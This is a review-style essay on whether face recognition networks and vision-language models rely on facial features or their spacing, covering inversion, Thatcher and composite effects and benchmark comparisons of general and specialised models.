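Sensitivity to the critical features appeared mainly in the last layers of the face-trained network. Across its 17 layers, this sensitivity correlated almost perfectly (0.98) with how well each layer's output worked for face verification. The correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because each layer builds on the one before and any two measures that improve with depth will correlate. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Abudarham and colleagues retrained only the final stages of the object-trained network on faces. Retraining the last stage brought verification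 accuracy to 83.3%. Retraining the last two brought it to 95.7% and produced embeddings almost indistinguishable from those of the fully face-trained network. The earlier layers had evidently learned enough about edges, colours and textures from objects, but the network still had to learn how to combine this information to tell people apart.

Rosemblaum, Guy and colleagues (2025), in *Concurrent emergence of view invariance, sensitivity to critical features*, asked what experience with faces a network needs. They built 64 training sets, combining eight numbers of people (from 2 to 1,000) with eight numbers of photographs per person (from 1 to 300). The networks needed variety in both. Verification accuracy never exceeded 75% with fewer than ten people, even with 300 photographs of each, or with fewer than five photographs per person, even with 1,000 people. With 500 or more people, ten photographs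 of each were enough for the network to place two views of one person closer together than the same view of two people. A network has to learn both what stays constant across photographs of one person and what differs between people, so it makes sense that it needs repeated photographs of many people.

Rosemblaum and colleagues then examined how well sensitivity to each group of features predicted a network's performance. The table gives adjusted *R*², the share of the variation between the 64 training sets that a straight line accounts for:

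| Sensitivity to | Verification accuracy | Recognition across views |
|---|---|---|
| Critical features | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Non-critical features | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Networks that recognise people better respond more to changes in the critical features, but this relation is much weaker for the non-critical ones. In a fully trained network, faces with altered critical features were as far from the reference photograph in the embedding space as other people's faces were. This nearly shows that the network's decision depends on these features, since an edit that moves an embedding as far as a change of person should usually make the network reject the match.

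The faces in the study were white, and Abudarham and colleagues point out that hair and eye colour may distinguish few people in populations where most people have dark hair and dark eyes. They also claim only that the information the network uses correlates with the features people use, not that any part of the network measures lip thickness.

### Do the two results conflict?

Strehle and colleagues found that a network amplified changes in spacing, while the Tel Aviv group found that a network amplified changes in lips, eyes, eyebrows and hair. In both studies, the network left another kind of change at roughly its size in the pixels. In the Tel Aviv study, this included changes in eye distance.

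But the non-critical group mixes features with spacing, since it includes nose shape and mouth size along with eye distance. A weak response to the whole group could therefore hide a fairly strong response to one of its members. The critical edits also replaced several features at once, including hair, while Strehle and colleagues exchanged only the eyes or only the mouth. The largest effect that Strehle and colleagues found came from the height of the mouth, which Abudarham and colleagues do not name as a non-critical feature.

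The choice of comparison photograph probably matters even more. Suppose two photographs of Anna, taken on different days, have embeddings a straight-line distance of 0.30 apart. An edit to one photograph moves its embedding by 0.10, at right angles to the difference between the two embeddings. The edited photograph is now 0.10 from its original, which is a clear shift, but its distance from the other photograph has risen only from 0.30 to √(0.30² + 0.10²), or about 0.32. An edit that moves the embedding by 0.40 in the same direction is hard to miss in either comparison, since it raises the distance from the other photograph to 0.50. These numbers are invented, but the geometry holds for embeddings of any length. A network can therefore reliably register a change in spacing and still treat the face as nearly the same when it compares photographs from different days.

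On the evidence so far, face recognition networks seem to encode spacing, and may encode it more strongly than a swap of the eyes or mouth. When they match different photographs of a person, the features critical to human recognition probably matter more than eye distance. This second conclusion is less certain because the main results concern groups of features. A better experiment would change eye distance and lip thickness separately, by the same number of standard deviations, and measure the true and false match rates across different photographs. None of these researchers ran such an experiment.

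### Why spacing can be the more robust cue

The critical features serve recognition well, but a network may still have reason to learn spacing. In *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition*, Jang, Sinha and Boix (2025) argue that arrangement survives changes in viewing conditions that alter the local detail.

Jang and colleagues began with patterns of four handwritten letters, because the letters and their layout can be varied independently. In one task, every class of pattern had the same layout but a different set of letters. In the other, every class used the letters L, R, N and M in a different layout. A network was given a rotated or shrunken pattern and had to find its match among four others, all from classes not used in training. The networks learned both tasks well, but when the researchers switched to letters that had not appeared in the training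 patterns, accuracy fell sharply on the letter task and stayed the same on the layout task.

Jang and colleagues also trained networks on patterns whose class could be identified from either the letters or their layout. When tested with one cue at a time, these networks did much better with layout. Individual units in the early layers responded mostly to particular letters, and units in later layers increasingly responded to layout. They suggest that layout is robust because it is represented in later layers, which are less affected by changes in individual pixels. The preference for layout was stronger in a transformer, in which any patch of an image can exchange information with any other, than in a convolutional network, which builds up from small neighbouring regions. It also depended on the training objective.

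However, the letters moved between squares of a five-by-five grid, and moving a letter a whole square is more like changing first-order configuration than moving an eye by 6 mm. Tests on faces are therefore important, but there is less evidence from them. Jang and colleagues trained networks on photographs of up to 350 people, rotated and rescaled, and tested them on a few computer-generated faces. One group of faces differed in the size of the eyes and mouth and the position of the eye corners, and a second group differed in the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth. The networks recognised the second group better, while networks trained on objects showed no such difference.

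The spacing and feature edits were not matched for size, so the objection to Strehle and colleagues applies here too. The feature edits also left out most of the features Abudarham and colleagues found critical, such as hair, eye colour and eyebrow thickness. The result therefore favours spacing only over the size and outline of features, not over features in general.

Which cue is more robust also depends on what changes between pictures. Rotating or shrinking a photograph preserves the ratios between distances, but turning the head changes them. If Anna turns her head by 30 degrees, her eyes are about 52 pixels apart in the picture instead of 60, since the cosine of 30 degrees is 0.87. Her lip thickness and eye colour barely change. A network that has to recognise people from the side as well as the front would probably do better to rely less on eye distance. Jang and colleagues turned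 their test faces by no more than five degrees, so relying on eye distance was hardly a disadvantage in their test. This may partly explain why they found a preference for spacing and the Tel Aviv group did not, but I can't cite an experiment that varied head turns to test this.

### Shape against texture

A spacing edit changes only the shape of a face, while exchanging the eyes changes shape, colour and surface detail together. Several researchers have therefore compared shape with texture, meaning the colours and markings of the face's surface. Shape here includes both the width of a nose and the distance between the eyes, so these experiments can't show whether networks respond more to features or to spacing, but they do show how much networks rely on surface appearance.

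In *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*, Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021) generated faces from a three-dimensional model with separate controls for shape and texture. Fourteen people rated from memory how closely the faces resembled four of their colleagues. Only the shape settings predicted these ratings.

Daube and colleagues then trained five networks with the same basic design for different tasks, using about three million generated faces. Networks trained only to separate identities encoded three-dimensional shape least faithfully. Autoencoders, which compress a picture and then reconstruct it, encoded shape most faithfully and predicted people's ratings best. Daube and colleagues suggest that a network can separate identities by relying on a few isolated features, whereas reconstructing a whole face leaves less room for such shortcuts. This explanation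 fits the findings on critical features quite well.

Strehle and Tong (2025), in *Face-trained deep neural network shows human-like shape bias in face similarity judgments*, compared the influence of shape and texture on how similar faces are judged to be. People saw a target face and two alternatives that differed from it in shape or texture, and chose the more similar one. With frontal faces, people's choices favoured shape in 70.1% of trials and a face-trained network's in 60.4%. When the alternatives were turned by 22.5 degrees, the figures were 60.1% and 58.3%. The network's shape bias correlated with people's at about 0.5. These percentages depend on how much shape and texture varied in the test faces, so the agreement between people and the network is more informative than the size of either bias.

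The largest recent comparison, *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026), complicates the case for autoencoders. It compared six networks of the same design with the judgements of 864 people. All six did about equally well on random pairs of frontal faces from a three-dimensional model, so the study also used pairs chosen to make the networks disagree.

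Across all conditions, three networks tied for the best match with people's judgements: one trained to identify people in real photographs, one trained to classify objects, and one trained to recover the settings, such as shape, texture, pose and lighting, that a graphics program had used to generate a face. The autoencoders did well only in some conditions. On the most realistic faces, the network trained to identify people in photographs performed best overall. No network matched people's judgements as closely as is possible given how much people disagree with each other.

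The object-trained network did surprisingly well, given how poorly such networks verified faces for Abudarham and colleagues. But Guo and colleagues used the layer of each network that best matched people's judgements, while Abudarham and colleagues drew their main comparison from the layer just before the output. The tasks also differed, and a network may rank pairs of faces by similarity much as people do but still be unable to determine whether two photographs show the same person.

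### What the training task teaches

Strehle and colleagues attribute their result to the task the network is trained on. A network that must label every house "house" gains little from the positions of the windows, and it would be wrong to give two houses different labels. A face recognition network has to tell apart faces that all share the same first-order configuration, so small differences in arrangement are useful. Strehle and colleagues did not test an object-trained network on their edited faces, but Jang and colleagues' comparison gives the explanation some support.

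Zeng and colleagues isolated the effect of the task more cleanly, though with abstract patterns. They took a network already trained on objects and retrained copies of it on the pentagons their students had sorted, 20 on the distance set and 20 on the symbol set. All the copies had the same design and starting point, so the differences between the two groups came from the task and its patterns. Copies trained on distances lost accuracy when the experimenters inverted or misaligned a pattern, showed only part of it, or added a foreign symbol. Copies trained on symbols lost less accuracy from inversion and misalignment, and improved in the other two tests, perhaps because the changes removed a distracting symbol.

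The full set of whole-face effects arose only when the task required the network to use configuration. However, the training pictures were noisy copies of a small set of patterns, and a network that had memorised those patterns whole would also do badly when they changed.

Networks trained to recognise objects had earlier seemed almost insensitive to configuration. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, concluded that such networks encode short stretches of outline but not how these fit together. Baker and Elder (2022) then cut silhouettes of objects in half, flipped the bottom half and rejoined the pieces, which disrupted the overall shape but kept most of the local outline. The change made objects harder for people to recognise but had little effect on the networks. According to AZoLifeSciences' *DCNNs are insensitive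 to object configuration* (2022), changes intended to make the networks more like the brain did not help, and Elder speculated that the networks would need to learn a broader range of tasks than naming categories.

Later work supports the idea that training matters, but shows that the earlier conclusion was too broad. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) object that flipping half a silhouette does not change a symmetrical shape, and that silhouettes can hide subtle differences. They instead made picture puzzles in which the same 16 square patches form, for example, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another, so no single patch can give the answer. A model scores only if it names both pictures correctly, which guessing among the nine categories would achieve about once in 81 attempts.

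Across 86 models, the scores ranged from almost nothing to near the human level. Two transformers of the same size show how little this has to do with ordinary accuracy. One had learned from labelled objects and the other from images paired with text:

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary object photographs | Both pictures of a puzzle correct |
|---|---|---|
| Object labels | 76.35% | 23.61% |
| Images paired with text | 74.96% | 77.78% |

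Models that learned from unlabeled images also scored well, but three methods known to make networks rely more on shape than on texture hardly raised the puzzle scores. A preference for shape over texture is therefore poor evidence that a network is sensitive to arrangement, and the same caution should apply to the shape biases measured with faces.

To look for the mechanism, Doshi and colleagues let each patch in the middle layers of one high-scoring transformer exchange information only with its near neighbours, and the score collapsed. When they allowed only exchanges with distant patches, the score changed little. In *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), they add that high-scoring models preserve information about position into their deeper layers. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025) describes a test of disturbed spatial relations in which models trained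 without object labels outperformed conventionally trained ones, and sometimes people. Some convolutional networks trained to fill in hidden parts of images were also sensitive to global structure, so a transformer isn't essential.

These puzzles rearrange large pieces of an object, and a wolf and an elephant differ far more than two people's faces do. A model could solve every puzzle and still fail to detect that a person's eyes had been moved apart by 6 mm.

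## Do models show the inversion, Thatcher and composite effects, and what would that prove?

Networks trained to tell people apart show all three effects. Each effect has more than one possible cause, so this doesn't prove that the networks process faces as people do. The inversion effect is the weakest evidence of the three. A network trained on upright faces will usually do badly with inverted ones whichever cue it uses, so the effect alone can't show that the network relies on configuration.

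### Inversion and the training task

Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, found an inversion effect in networks trained to recognise faces but not in networks trained to recognise objects. Networks trained both to recognise objects and to detect faces, with a matched amount of face experience, also lacked the effect. The effect depended on what the network had learned, since networks trained on upside-down faces did worse with upright ones, and a network trained to tell cars apart did worse with upside-down cars.

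In *The Face Inversion Effect in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Tian, Xie and colleagues (2022) compared face-trained and object-trained versions of VGG-16 and AlexNet to separate the effect of the training task from that of network design. They retrained only the last layer of each network to identify 30 new people and 30 individual cups from upright photographs, then tested the networks on upright and inverted photographs. In both face-trained networks, inversion reduced accuracy more for faces than for cups. In the object-trained networks, the difference was not significant (p = 0.11 for AlexNet and 0.32 for VGG-16), but this doesn't rule out a small effect.

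The face-trained VGG-16 labelled 83% of the inverted faces as cups, while the object-trained AlexNet still labelled 99.7% of them as faces. To find out why, Tian and colleagues examined activity in the face-trained network's later layers. In one of these layers, the average patterns for different people had a correlation of 0.27 when the faces were upright and 0.84 when they were inverted, so the network produced similar patterns for different people when they were upside down. The average pattern for inverted faces also resembled the one for cups (0.66) much more than the one for upright faces (−0.04).

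Tian and colleagues conclude that the network represents inverted faces as objects, as an old theory says people do. A simpler explanation is that the network had learned to tell apart only upright faces and responded in much the same way to anything else. Inverted faces and cups may have produced similar responses only because both were unfamiliar. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by adding inverted cars, scrambled faces and patches of noise, and checking whether they all produce a similar pattern.

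### How the effects grow with experience

In *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026) measured how much experience a network needs. They trained 1,224 networks of the same design on photographs of White adults, varying the number of people and the number of photographs of each. The training sets ranged from two photographs to 300,000. The networks then compared pairs of photographs of people outside the training set.

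The measure was the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher similarity than a randomly chosen different-person pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows how far the AUC for one kind of face exceeded the AUC for another:

| Training photographs | Upright over inverted (White adults) | White over Asian adults | Adults over babies |
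|---|---|---|---|
| 2–9 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 10–99 | 0.006 | 0.073 | 0.028 |
| 100–999 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 0.038 |
| 1,000–9,999 | 0.089 | 0.164 | 0.124 |
| 10,000–99,999 | 0.180 | 0.175 | 0.191 |

The inversion effect grew because the networks became much better at recognising upright White adults, while their performance on inverted faces stayed low. The size of the effect is therefore a better measure of how well a network has learned its training material than of which cue it uses. When Guy and colleagues held the total at 10,000 photographs, it made no clear difference whether the photographs came from 50 people or 1,000.

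Children's inversion effects grow in a similar way, mostly because they get better at recognizing upright faces. Guy and colleagues claim only that experience is enough to produce such effects in an artificial system, since people may also have innate tendencies that a network lacks. Duchaine et al. (2023) attribute people's skill with upright faces to both experience and evolved mechanisms.

Performance on babies' faces fell further and further behind performance on adults' faces. In the best-trained group, the gap was 0.191, meaning the network ranked a same-person pair above a different-person pair about 19 percentage points less often for babies than for adults. An operator who kept the same false match rate for both ages would therefore generally have to accept a lower true match rate for babies.

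This result may overstate the effect of experience. The baby test used only 44 photographs, of infants aged four to six months, from a different collection than the adult photographs. Babies may also be harder for any system to tell apart. The tiny gap after two to nine training photographs doesn't rule this out, because a network that is almost guessing will do about equally badly on easy and hard faces.

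Other evidence still makes experience a plausible cause. Guy and colleagues cite Siddiqui and colleagues, who found that leading networks trained mainly on adults recognise children's faces notably less well. They also report that adults who work with children, such as teachers, don't show the usual human disadvantage with children's faces. Exposure alone doesn't remove that disadvantage, so people apparently need practice at telling children apart. Adding the missing group to a network's training set may help, since Guy and colleagues report that training on both White and Asian faces greatly reduces the gap between those groups. We can learn little from results on babies or children in general about 16-year-olds, whose faces are closer to those of adults.

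### Networks that learned only objects

Some networks trained on objects seem to show a face inversion effect. In *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) took five networks trained on object images in which human faces had been blurred, and retrained the last layer of each to separate faces from objects. When new faces were turned upside down, the networks classified them as faces between 5.0 and 8.1 percentage points less often. Turning objects upside down did not lower accuracy, and slightly raised it in two networks.

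These figures, which seem to contradict the earlier findings, are for telling a face from an object, whereas Tian's networks had to name an individual. The last layer of the networks tested here had also been trained on nearly 13,000 photographs of faces.

The comparison with objects is also weaker than it looks. A network that sorts images only into "face" and "object" is unlikely to misclassify an inverted lorry, because inversion doesn't make a lorry look like a face. A fairer control would make the network separate lorries from everything else. Zhao and colleagues also tested pictures of objects that happen to look like faces. The networks labelled 13% to 20% of these as faces, compared with 5% to 7% of ordinary objects. This suggests some sensitivity to first-order configuration, though the networks still rejected most of the face-like objects.

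Inversion can also cause errors in tasks other than face recognition. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested vision-language models on whether one picture could be a rotated version of another. The models almost never accepted a false match but often missed a true one. An inversion test of such a model therefore needs to include non-face objects for comparison.

### The Thatcher illusion as a distance

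A network can't report that a face looks grotesque. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, therefore restated the Thatcher illusion in terms of distances. If flipping the eyes and mouth is more noticeable in an upright face, the normal and altered versions should be farther apart in the network's representation when both are upright than when both are inverted. Their index is

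Thatcher index = (*d*_upright − *d*_inverted) / (*d*_upright + *d*_inverted)

where *d* is the distance between the normal and altered faces. Suppose that the two versions of Anna's portrait are 0.30 apart when upright and 0.10 apart when inverted. The index is (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.30 + 0.10), or 0.5. If both distances were 0.20, it would be 0. Raw pixels always give 0, because turning both pictures over changes the same pixels by the same amounts. The index is also blind to the overall size of the distances, so 0.03 and 0.01 would again give 0.5.

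Jacob and colleagues computed the index at every layer of three networks with similar designs, using 20 faces:

| Network | Thatcher index |
|---|---|
| Trained on faces | Positive, rising through the layers and still high in the last ones |
| Trained on objects | Positive in some middle and later layers, slightly negative in the last two |
| Untrained | No effect |

So training on faces produces the strongest effect. But the index can also be high when a network is less sensitive to every change in an inverted face. The face-trained network was VGG-Face, in which Tian and colleagues found almost identical patterns for different inverted faces. If a network shrinks every difference between inverted faces to a third of its upright size, any edit will score 0.5, so replacing Anna's eyes with Beth's would produce as large an "illusion" as turning Anna's eyes upside down.

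The whitened eyes that psychologists used are a suitable control because people find them no less odd in an inverted face. If a network has a high index for flipped eyes and mouths but an index near zero for whitened eyes, it shares the human pattern. If both indices are high, the network is poor at registering anything in an inverted face.

### Image generators and human ratings

The most detailed test of the illusion in machines uses image generators. Many of these models learn by predicting noise added to photographs, and their errors tend to be smaller for pictures like the ones they learned from. In *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, Fukiage (2026) used this error to measure how unnatural a picture is for the model. Because the error also depends heavily on how much detail a picture contains, Fukiage subtracted the error for the original picture from the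 error for an altered version of it.

Fukiage flipped the eyes and mouth in 140 photographs of faces and presented the originals and the altered versions both upright and inverted. The test covered 25 image and video generators. For comparison, 143 people rated how natural individual pictures looked on a five-point scale. To put people and models on a common scale, Fukiage divided each difference by its standard deviation across all the pairs:

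| | Cost of the flip, upright | Cost of the flip, inverted |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.73 | 1.09 |
| Median of 25 generators | 2.24 | 0.84 |

With these figures, Jacob's formula gives about 0.43 for people and 0.45 for the generators. The generators also agreed with people about which faces the flip had spoiled most, with a median correlation of 0.75. Part of this agreement comes from the general difference between upright and inverted pictures, and removing that difference lowers the median to 0.41. That is still substantial for models that never learned from human ratings of these faces. Standard measures of image quality correlated at only about 0.1 with people's judgements, so the generators were probably not just reacting to blur or other damage from editing.

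The effect also appeared in generators trained only on ImageNet, a general collection of labelled photographs, so it doesn't require a dataset of faces. The largest of these generators reached a correlation of 0.58 with people's ratings.

This is good evidence that generators share the human pattern, but it doesn't show why they do. In an upright portrait, the altered eyes are upside down on the page. In an inverted portrait, they are the right way up and the original eyes are upside down. If the generators only assigned low probability to upside-down eyes and mouths, the flip would raise their error on upright faces and lower it on inverted ones. It raised their error on both, so they must also respond to something else, such as the mismatch between the eyes and the rest of the face or a trace of the editing.

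But the mismatch need not matter more in upright faces. Suppose it adds 1.54 in both upright and inverted faces, and which way up the parts are adds another 0.70 in upright faces and subtracts 0.70 in inverted ones. The totals are then 1.54 + 0.70 = 2.24 for upright faces and 1.54 − 0.70 = 0.84 for inverted ones, which match the medians exactly. Two free quantities can always fit two results, so this calculation proves nothing about how the generators work. But it does show that the illusion could come partly from which way up each part is, without any special processing of upright faces as wholes. An experimenter could check by showing the eyes and mouth without the surrounding face.

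### The composite effect

In *Distinct Computational Mechanisms Underlie Holistic Processing of Faces and Non-Face Line Patterns*, Akbari and Dobs (2025) tested networks with pairs of pictures that had the same top half and different bottom halves. If a network combines the halves, its representations of the two pictures should be less similar when the halves are aligned than when they are misaligned. For example, if the similarity is 0.70 when aligned and 0.80 when misaligned, the composite effect is 0.10.

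One study compared three VGG-16 networks: one trained to identify 1,714 people, one trained to sort objects into 423 categories, and one untrained. Only the face-trained network showed a composite effect for faces. The effect peaked in the later layers and, as in people, broke down when the faces were upside down. Line patterns produced a composite effect in both trained networks, in earlier layers, whether the patterns were upright or upside down. The 29 people in the study showed composite effects of similar size for faces and line patterns, so the human effect may have a different cause for each.

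A composite effect is stronger evidence of holistic processing than an inversion effect is. The top halves are identical and the pictures are upright, so an unfamiliar orientation can't explain the result. A network that processed each half separately and gave each the same weight regardless of its position would show no difference between aligned and misaligned pairs.

However, a misaligned face is unfamiliar, so a face-trained network may respond only weakly to a bottom half that has been shifted sideways. The misaligned pair would then get a high similarity score even if the network had not separated the top halves from the bottom ones. To check this, an experimenter could show two bottom halves alone, in the normal and shifted positions, and measure how much the network's responses to them differ in each position. The task also differs, since people have to judge the top half and ignore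 the rest, whereas the similarity score covers the whole picture.

Even a clean composite effect would be weak evidence that a model measures the spacing between features. In *The composite-face effect survives asymmetric face distortions*, de Heering, Wallis and Maurer (2012) moved the eyes asymmetrically, so far that the faces no longer had the usual first-order configuration, and people still showed the effect. People evidently combine the halves of a face even when its layout is badly wrong, and a network could do the same without measuring the distance between the eyes.

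### Two-tone faces and reversed contrast

If networks perceived faces as people do, they should also cope with the unusual pictures that people can manage. Zhao, Parde and Tong (2025), in *Convolutional neural networks lack human-level robustness*, tested this with photographs of ten celebrities. They blurred the photographs, reversed their contrast as in a negative, or reduced them to pure black and white. A two-tone picture of this kind, also called a Mooney face, loses most of its texture but keeps the large areas of light and shadow. They report these percentages of correct identifications for people and for two networks trained on faces:

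| Pictures | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 97.1% | 96.7% |
| Blurred, contrast reversed | 69.8% | 24.2% |
| Two-tone | 76.2% | 37.5% |
| Two-tone, contrast reversed | 53.1% | 18.0% |

People and networks identified blurred faces equally well, so the networks didn't depend on fine detail. Reversing the contrast of the blurred faces lowered people's accuracy by 27 percentage points and the networks' by 73. A negative leaves every part of the face where it was, so the networks can't have been identifying people from distances between features measured independently of light and dark. They might still use distances but fail to locate the eyes and mouth when the contrast is reversed.

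These results count against a close match between networks and people, but they don't show that the networks ignore configuration. The networks were trained on ordinary photographs, so the unfamiliarity of negatives could explain the results. Upside-down faces are just as unfamiliar, which is why an inversion effect doesn't show that networks use configuration. A fairer test would include some negatives of other people in the training set, then check whether the networks could recognize negatives of the celebrities.

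Networks do better when they only have to detect a face. Zeman, Leers and Op de Beeck (2022) tested a face recognition network called DeepFace on two-tone faces in *Mooney Face Image Processing in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Compared to Humans*. With false alarms matched to the human rate, the network detected 63% of the upright faces and 42% of the inverted ones, while people detected 86% and 57%. The network was therefore somewhat sensitive to the overall pattern of a face without the usual texture, but detecting that pattern requires at most first-order configuration.

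### What picture puzzles add

The picture puzzles of Doshi and colleagues are a stricter test of arrangement because both pictures in a puzzle contain the same pieces. A ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network trained on objects, solved only 17% of them. In every layer, its representations of two pictures made from the same pieces were more similar than its representations of two pictures of the same kind of object. This was also true in the early layers of a high-scoring transformer, but in its later layers, pictures of the same kind of object had more similar representations.

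Doshi and colleagues also tested BagNets, networks that use only small patches of a picture and can't relate its distant parts. The three BagNets correctly named between 41% and 61% of ordinary object photographs but solved at most 5.5% of the puzzles. The low puzzle scores rule out the possibility that a model could solve the puzzles from the edges where two pieces meet. The photograph scores show how well a network can recognize ordinary objects without using the overall arrangement.

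The puzzles measure this ability more directly than the three face effects do, because they compare two familiar-looking pictures instead of a normal picture with a strange one. But the puzzles show objects, and the scores of object-trained networks don't show what a face-trained network would do. A face version would be hard to make, because rearranging large patches would destroy the first-order configuration.

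### From an effect to its cause

A program could show an inversion effect without using the distance between the eyes. Suppose it has learned from upright photographs to identify people using only a small patch around the left eye. When Anna's photograph is upside down, the fold of her upper eyelid lies below the iris, where the training photographs showed only lower eyelids, so the program will probably fail to recognise her.

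The program might even show the disproportionate effect that Yin found in people. Telling cups apart may depend on colour or a printed pattern, which survives inversion fairly well, while telling eyes apart depends on small differences in shape. Inversion would then impair the program's recognition of faces more than its recognition of cups, even though it uses a single feature in each case.

A simulation of the visual system supports the same point about mechanisms. In *Neural Tuning Size in a Model of Primate Visual Processing*, Tan and Poggio (2016) built a model that compares each new picture with 1,000 stored fragments of faces, called templates, and finds the best match for each template anywhere in the picture. They changed only the size of the templates. Small templates covered about 4% of the face, roughly an eye or a nose, and large ones covered 39%.

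The model produced the composite, inversion and part-whole effects with large templates, but with small ones the composite effect disappeared and the other two shrank. Incomplete coverage of the face does not explain the difference, because the 1,000 small templates together covered it more than 40 times over. A single large template was enough to produce a composite effect, and no template had to contain a whole face.

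The model has no step that measures spacing. A large template covers the shapes and positions of several parts, and the match gets worse when either changes. If real networks work like this, the composite effect is evidence of holistic processing, because it shows that some units combine information from an area larger than one feature. It does not show whether shape or spacing contributes more to the match. An inversion effect shows less, because it may shrink without vanishing when the templates are the size of a single feature.

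A single cause doesn't fit the human data very well, though. Tan and Poggio predict that people who show one of the three effects strongly should also show the others strongly, but Leong and colleagues later found almost no correlation between the composite effect and the other two. Template size may be enough to produce all three effects in a model without explaining why people differ from one another. It also isn't unusual for a model to show several effects at once, since *A specialized face-processing network* (2015) reports composite, inversion and other-race effects in another early simulation.

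*A Novel Explanation of the Inverted Face Effect* explains the inversion effect differently. It starts from the way the brain's first visual area maps a picture, by distance and angle from the point where the eyes are looking. Rotating a face shifts its image along the map's angle axis. Because the map has edges, some parts of the face run off one side and reappear on the other, which disrupts their arrangement. A network given pictures in this form still recognised half of the familiar faces when they were upside down, while a standard network did little better than chance. In this account, disrupted configuration causes the effect, but it produces the same loss of accuracy that the eye-patch program would show.

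It is more useful to test whether inversion affects some changes more than others. An experimenter could take Strehle and colleagues' spacing and feature edits and turn the edited faces upside down. If the network merely represents all inverted faces as more alike, the distances for moved mouths and exchanged mouths should shrink by the same proportion. If the distance for moved mouths falls by two-thirds and the distance for exchanged mouths by only a tenth, unfamiliarity alone is a poor explanation, and the network's response to spacing must depend on the face being upright.

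## What do vision-language models go by when they see and compare faces?

Vision-language models probably compare people partly by what surrounds the face, such as hair, ears and clothing. In *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) tested models on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people. They prepared three versions of each photograph: a tight square around the face, a looser square, and the whole picture.

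The general models in this comparison did not answer in words. Sony and colleagues took only the image encoder, the part of a vision-language model that turns a picture into embeddings, and compared the embeddings of two pictures. OpenCLIP, CLIP and BLIP-2 learned from pictures paired with text, while ArcFace and AdaFace are face recognition networks. The table gives true match rates at a false match rate of 0.01%:

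| Program | Tight crop | Looser crop | Whole picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 65.0% | 76.8% | 81.7% |
| CLIP | 63.5% | 69.0% | 70.7% |
| BLIP-2 | 78.9% | 82.0% | 41.9% |
| ArcFace | 98.9% | 99.1% | 32.9% |
| AdaFace, smaller training set | 99.0% | 99.2% | 56.2% |
| AdaFace, larger training set | 99.1% | 99.3% | 77.3% |

The whole picture adds hair, ears, shoulders and background to the tight crop, but no more of the face, so OpenCLIP's gain of almost 17 percentage points probably comes from these additions. Some of them have little to do with who somebody is. For example, two photographs of Anna from the same event show her in the same jacket, in front of the same wall.

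The size of the picture might also matter. Encoders usually resize every picture to one fixed size, which enlarges a tight crop and blurs it. But if the tight crop is a 112-by-112-pixel window from a 250-by-250-pixel picture, it covers a fifth of the area. OpenCLIP would then have received less facial detail from the whole picture than from the crop, yet it did better with the whole picture. A more serious alternative is that OpenCLIP was trained on ordinary pictures, in which faces come with hair and shoulders, and handles tight crops badly because they differ from those pictures. An experimenter could test this by keeping the whole picture and replacing only the background, clothes or hair, but Sony and colleagues did not.

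Unfamiliarity is also the most likely reason ArcFace's accuracy collapsed. Face recognition networks are trained on tight, aligned crops, and in the whole picture the face is smaller and the eyes are in different positions. Of the two versions of AdaFace, which share the same design, the one trained on more data lost much less accuracy. BLIP-2 did best with the looser crop and lost half its accuracy on the whole picture, so not all general encoders benefit from more background.

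General encoders must contribute more than information about the surroundings. On another collection, whose photographs were already tightly cropped, adding BLIP-2's similarity score to AdaFace's raised the true match rate from 72.6% to 83.3% at a false match rate of 0.0001%. BLIP-2's score must therefore reflect useful information within the crop. AdaFace doesn't necessarily ignore that information, since combining two imperfect scores often helps when their errors differ.

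### The gap between general and specialised models

In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) tested 27 complete, open vision-language models by asking whether two photographs show the same person. They used 6,000 pairs from each of six collections. The best model, Qwen2-VL-7B, was right 81.1% of the time on average, compared with 97.3% for a face recognition network. Several models scored almost exactly 50%, no better than guessing.

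Qwen2-VL apparently depends on aspects of appearance that change with age. It was right on 93.3% of the pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, but on only 66.0% of the pairs in a collection chosen for age gaps of 30 years. The face recognition network fell only from 99.8% to 98.3%. All the pictures were tight crops, which may have put the general models at a disadvantage. The licences of the collections ruled out commercial models.

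Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, asked nine open models for a similarity score instead of a yes or no. They report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where a model wrongly accepts different-person pairs as often as it wrongly rejects same-person pairs. On a collection with about 20 pictures or video frames per person, the rate was 5.1% for a model trained specifically on faces and 8.5% for the best general model. On a second collection, with about four pictures per person, the rates rose to 29.5% and 34.4%. Öztürk and colleagues attribute the difference to averaging, because scores for single pairs of pictures are noisy and the errors partly cancel over many pairs.

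A newer benchmark seems to show a general model overtaking the specialised ones. Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*, gave four open models 200,000 pairs of uncropped photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild:

| Model | Equal error rate | Same-person pairs missed at a false match rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 21.4% |
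| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.5% | 42.7% |
| Ovis 2.6 30B | 3.0% | 65.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.3% | 63.6% |
| AdaFace | 5.6% | 6.1% |

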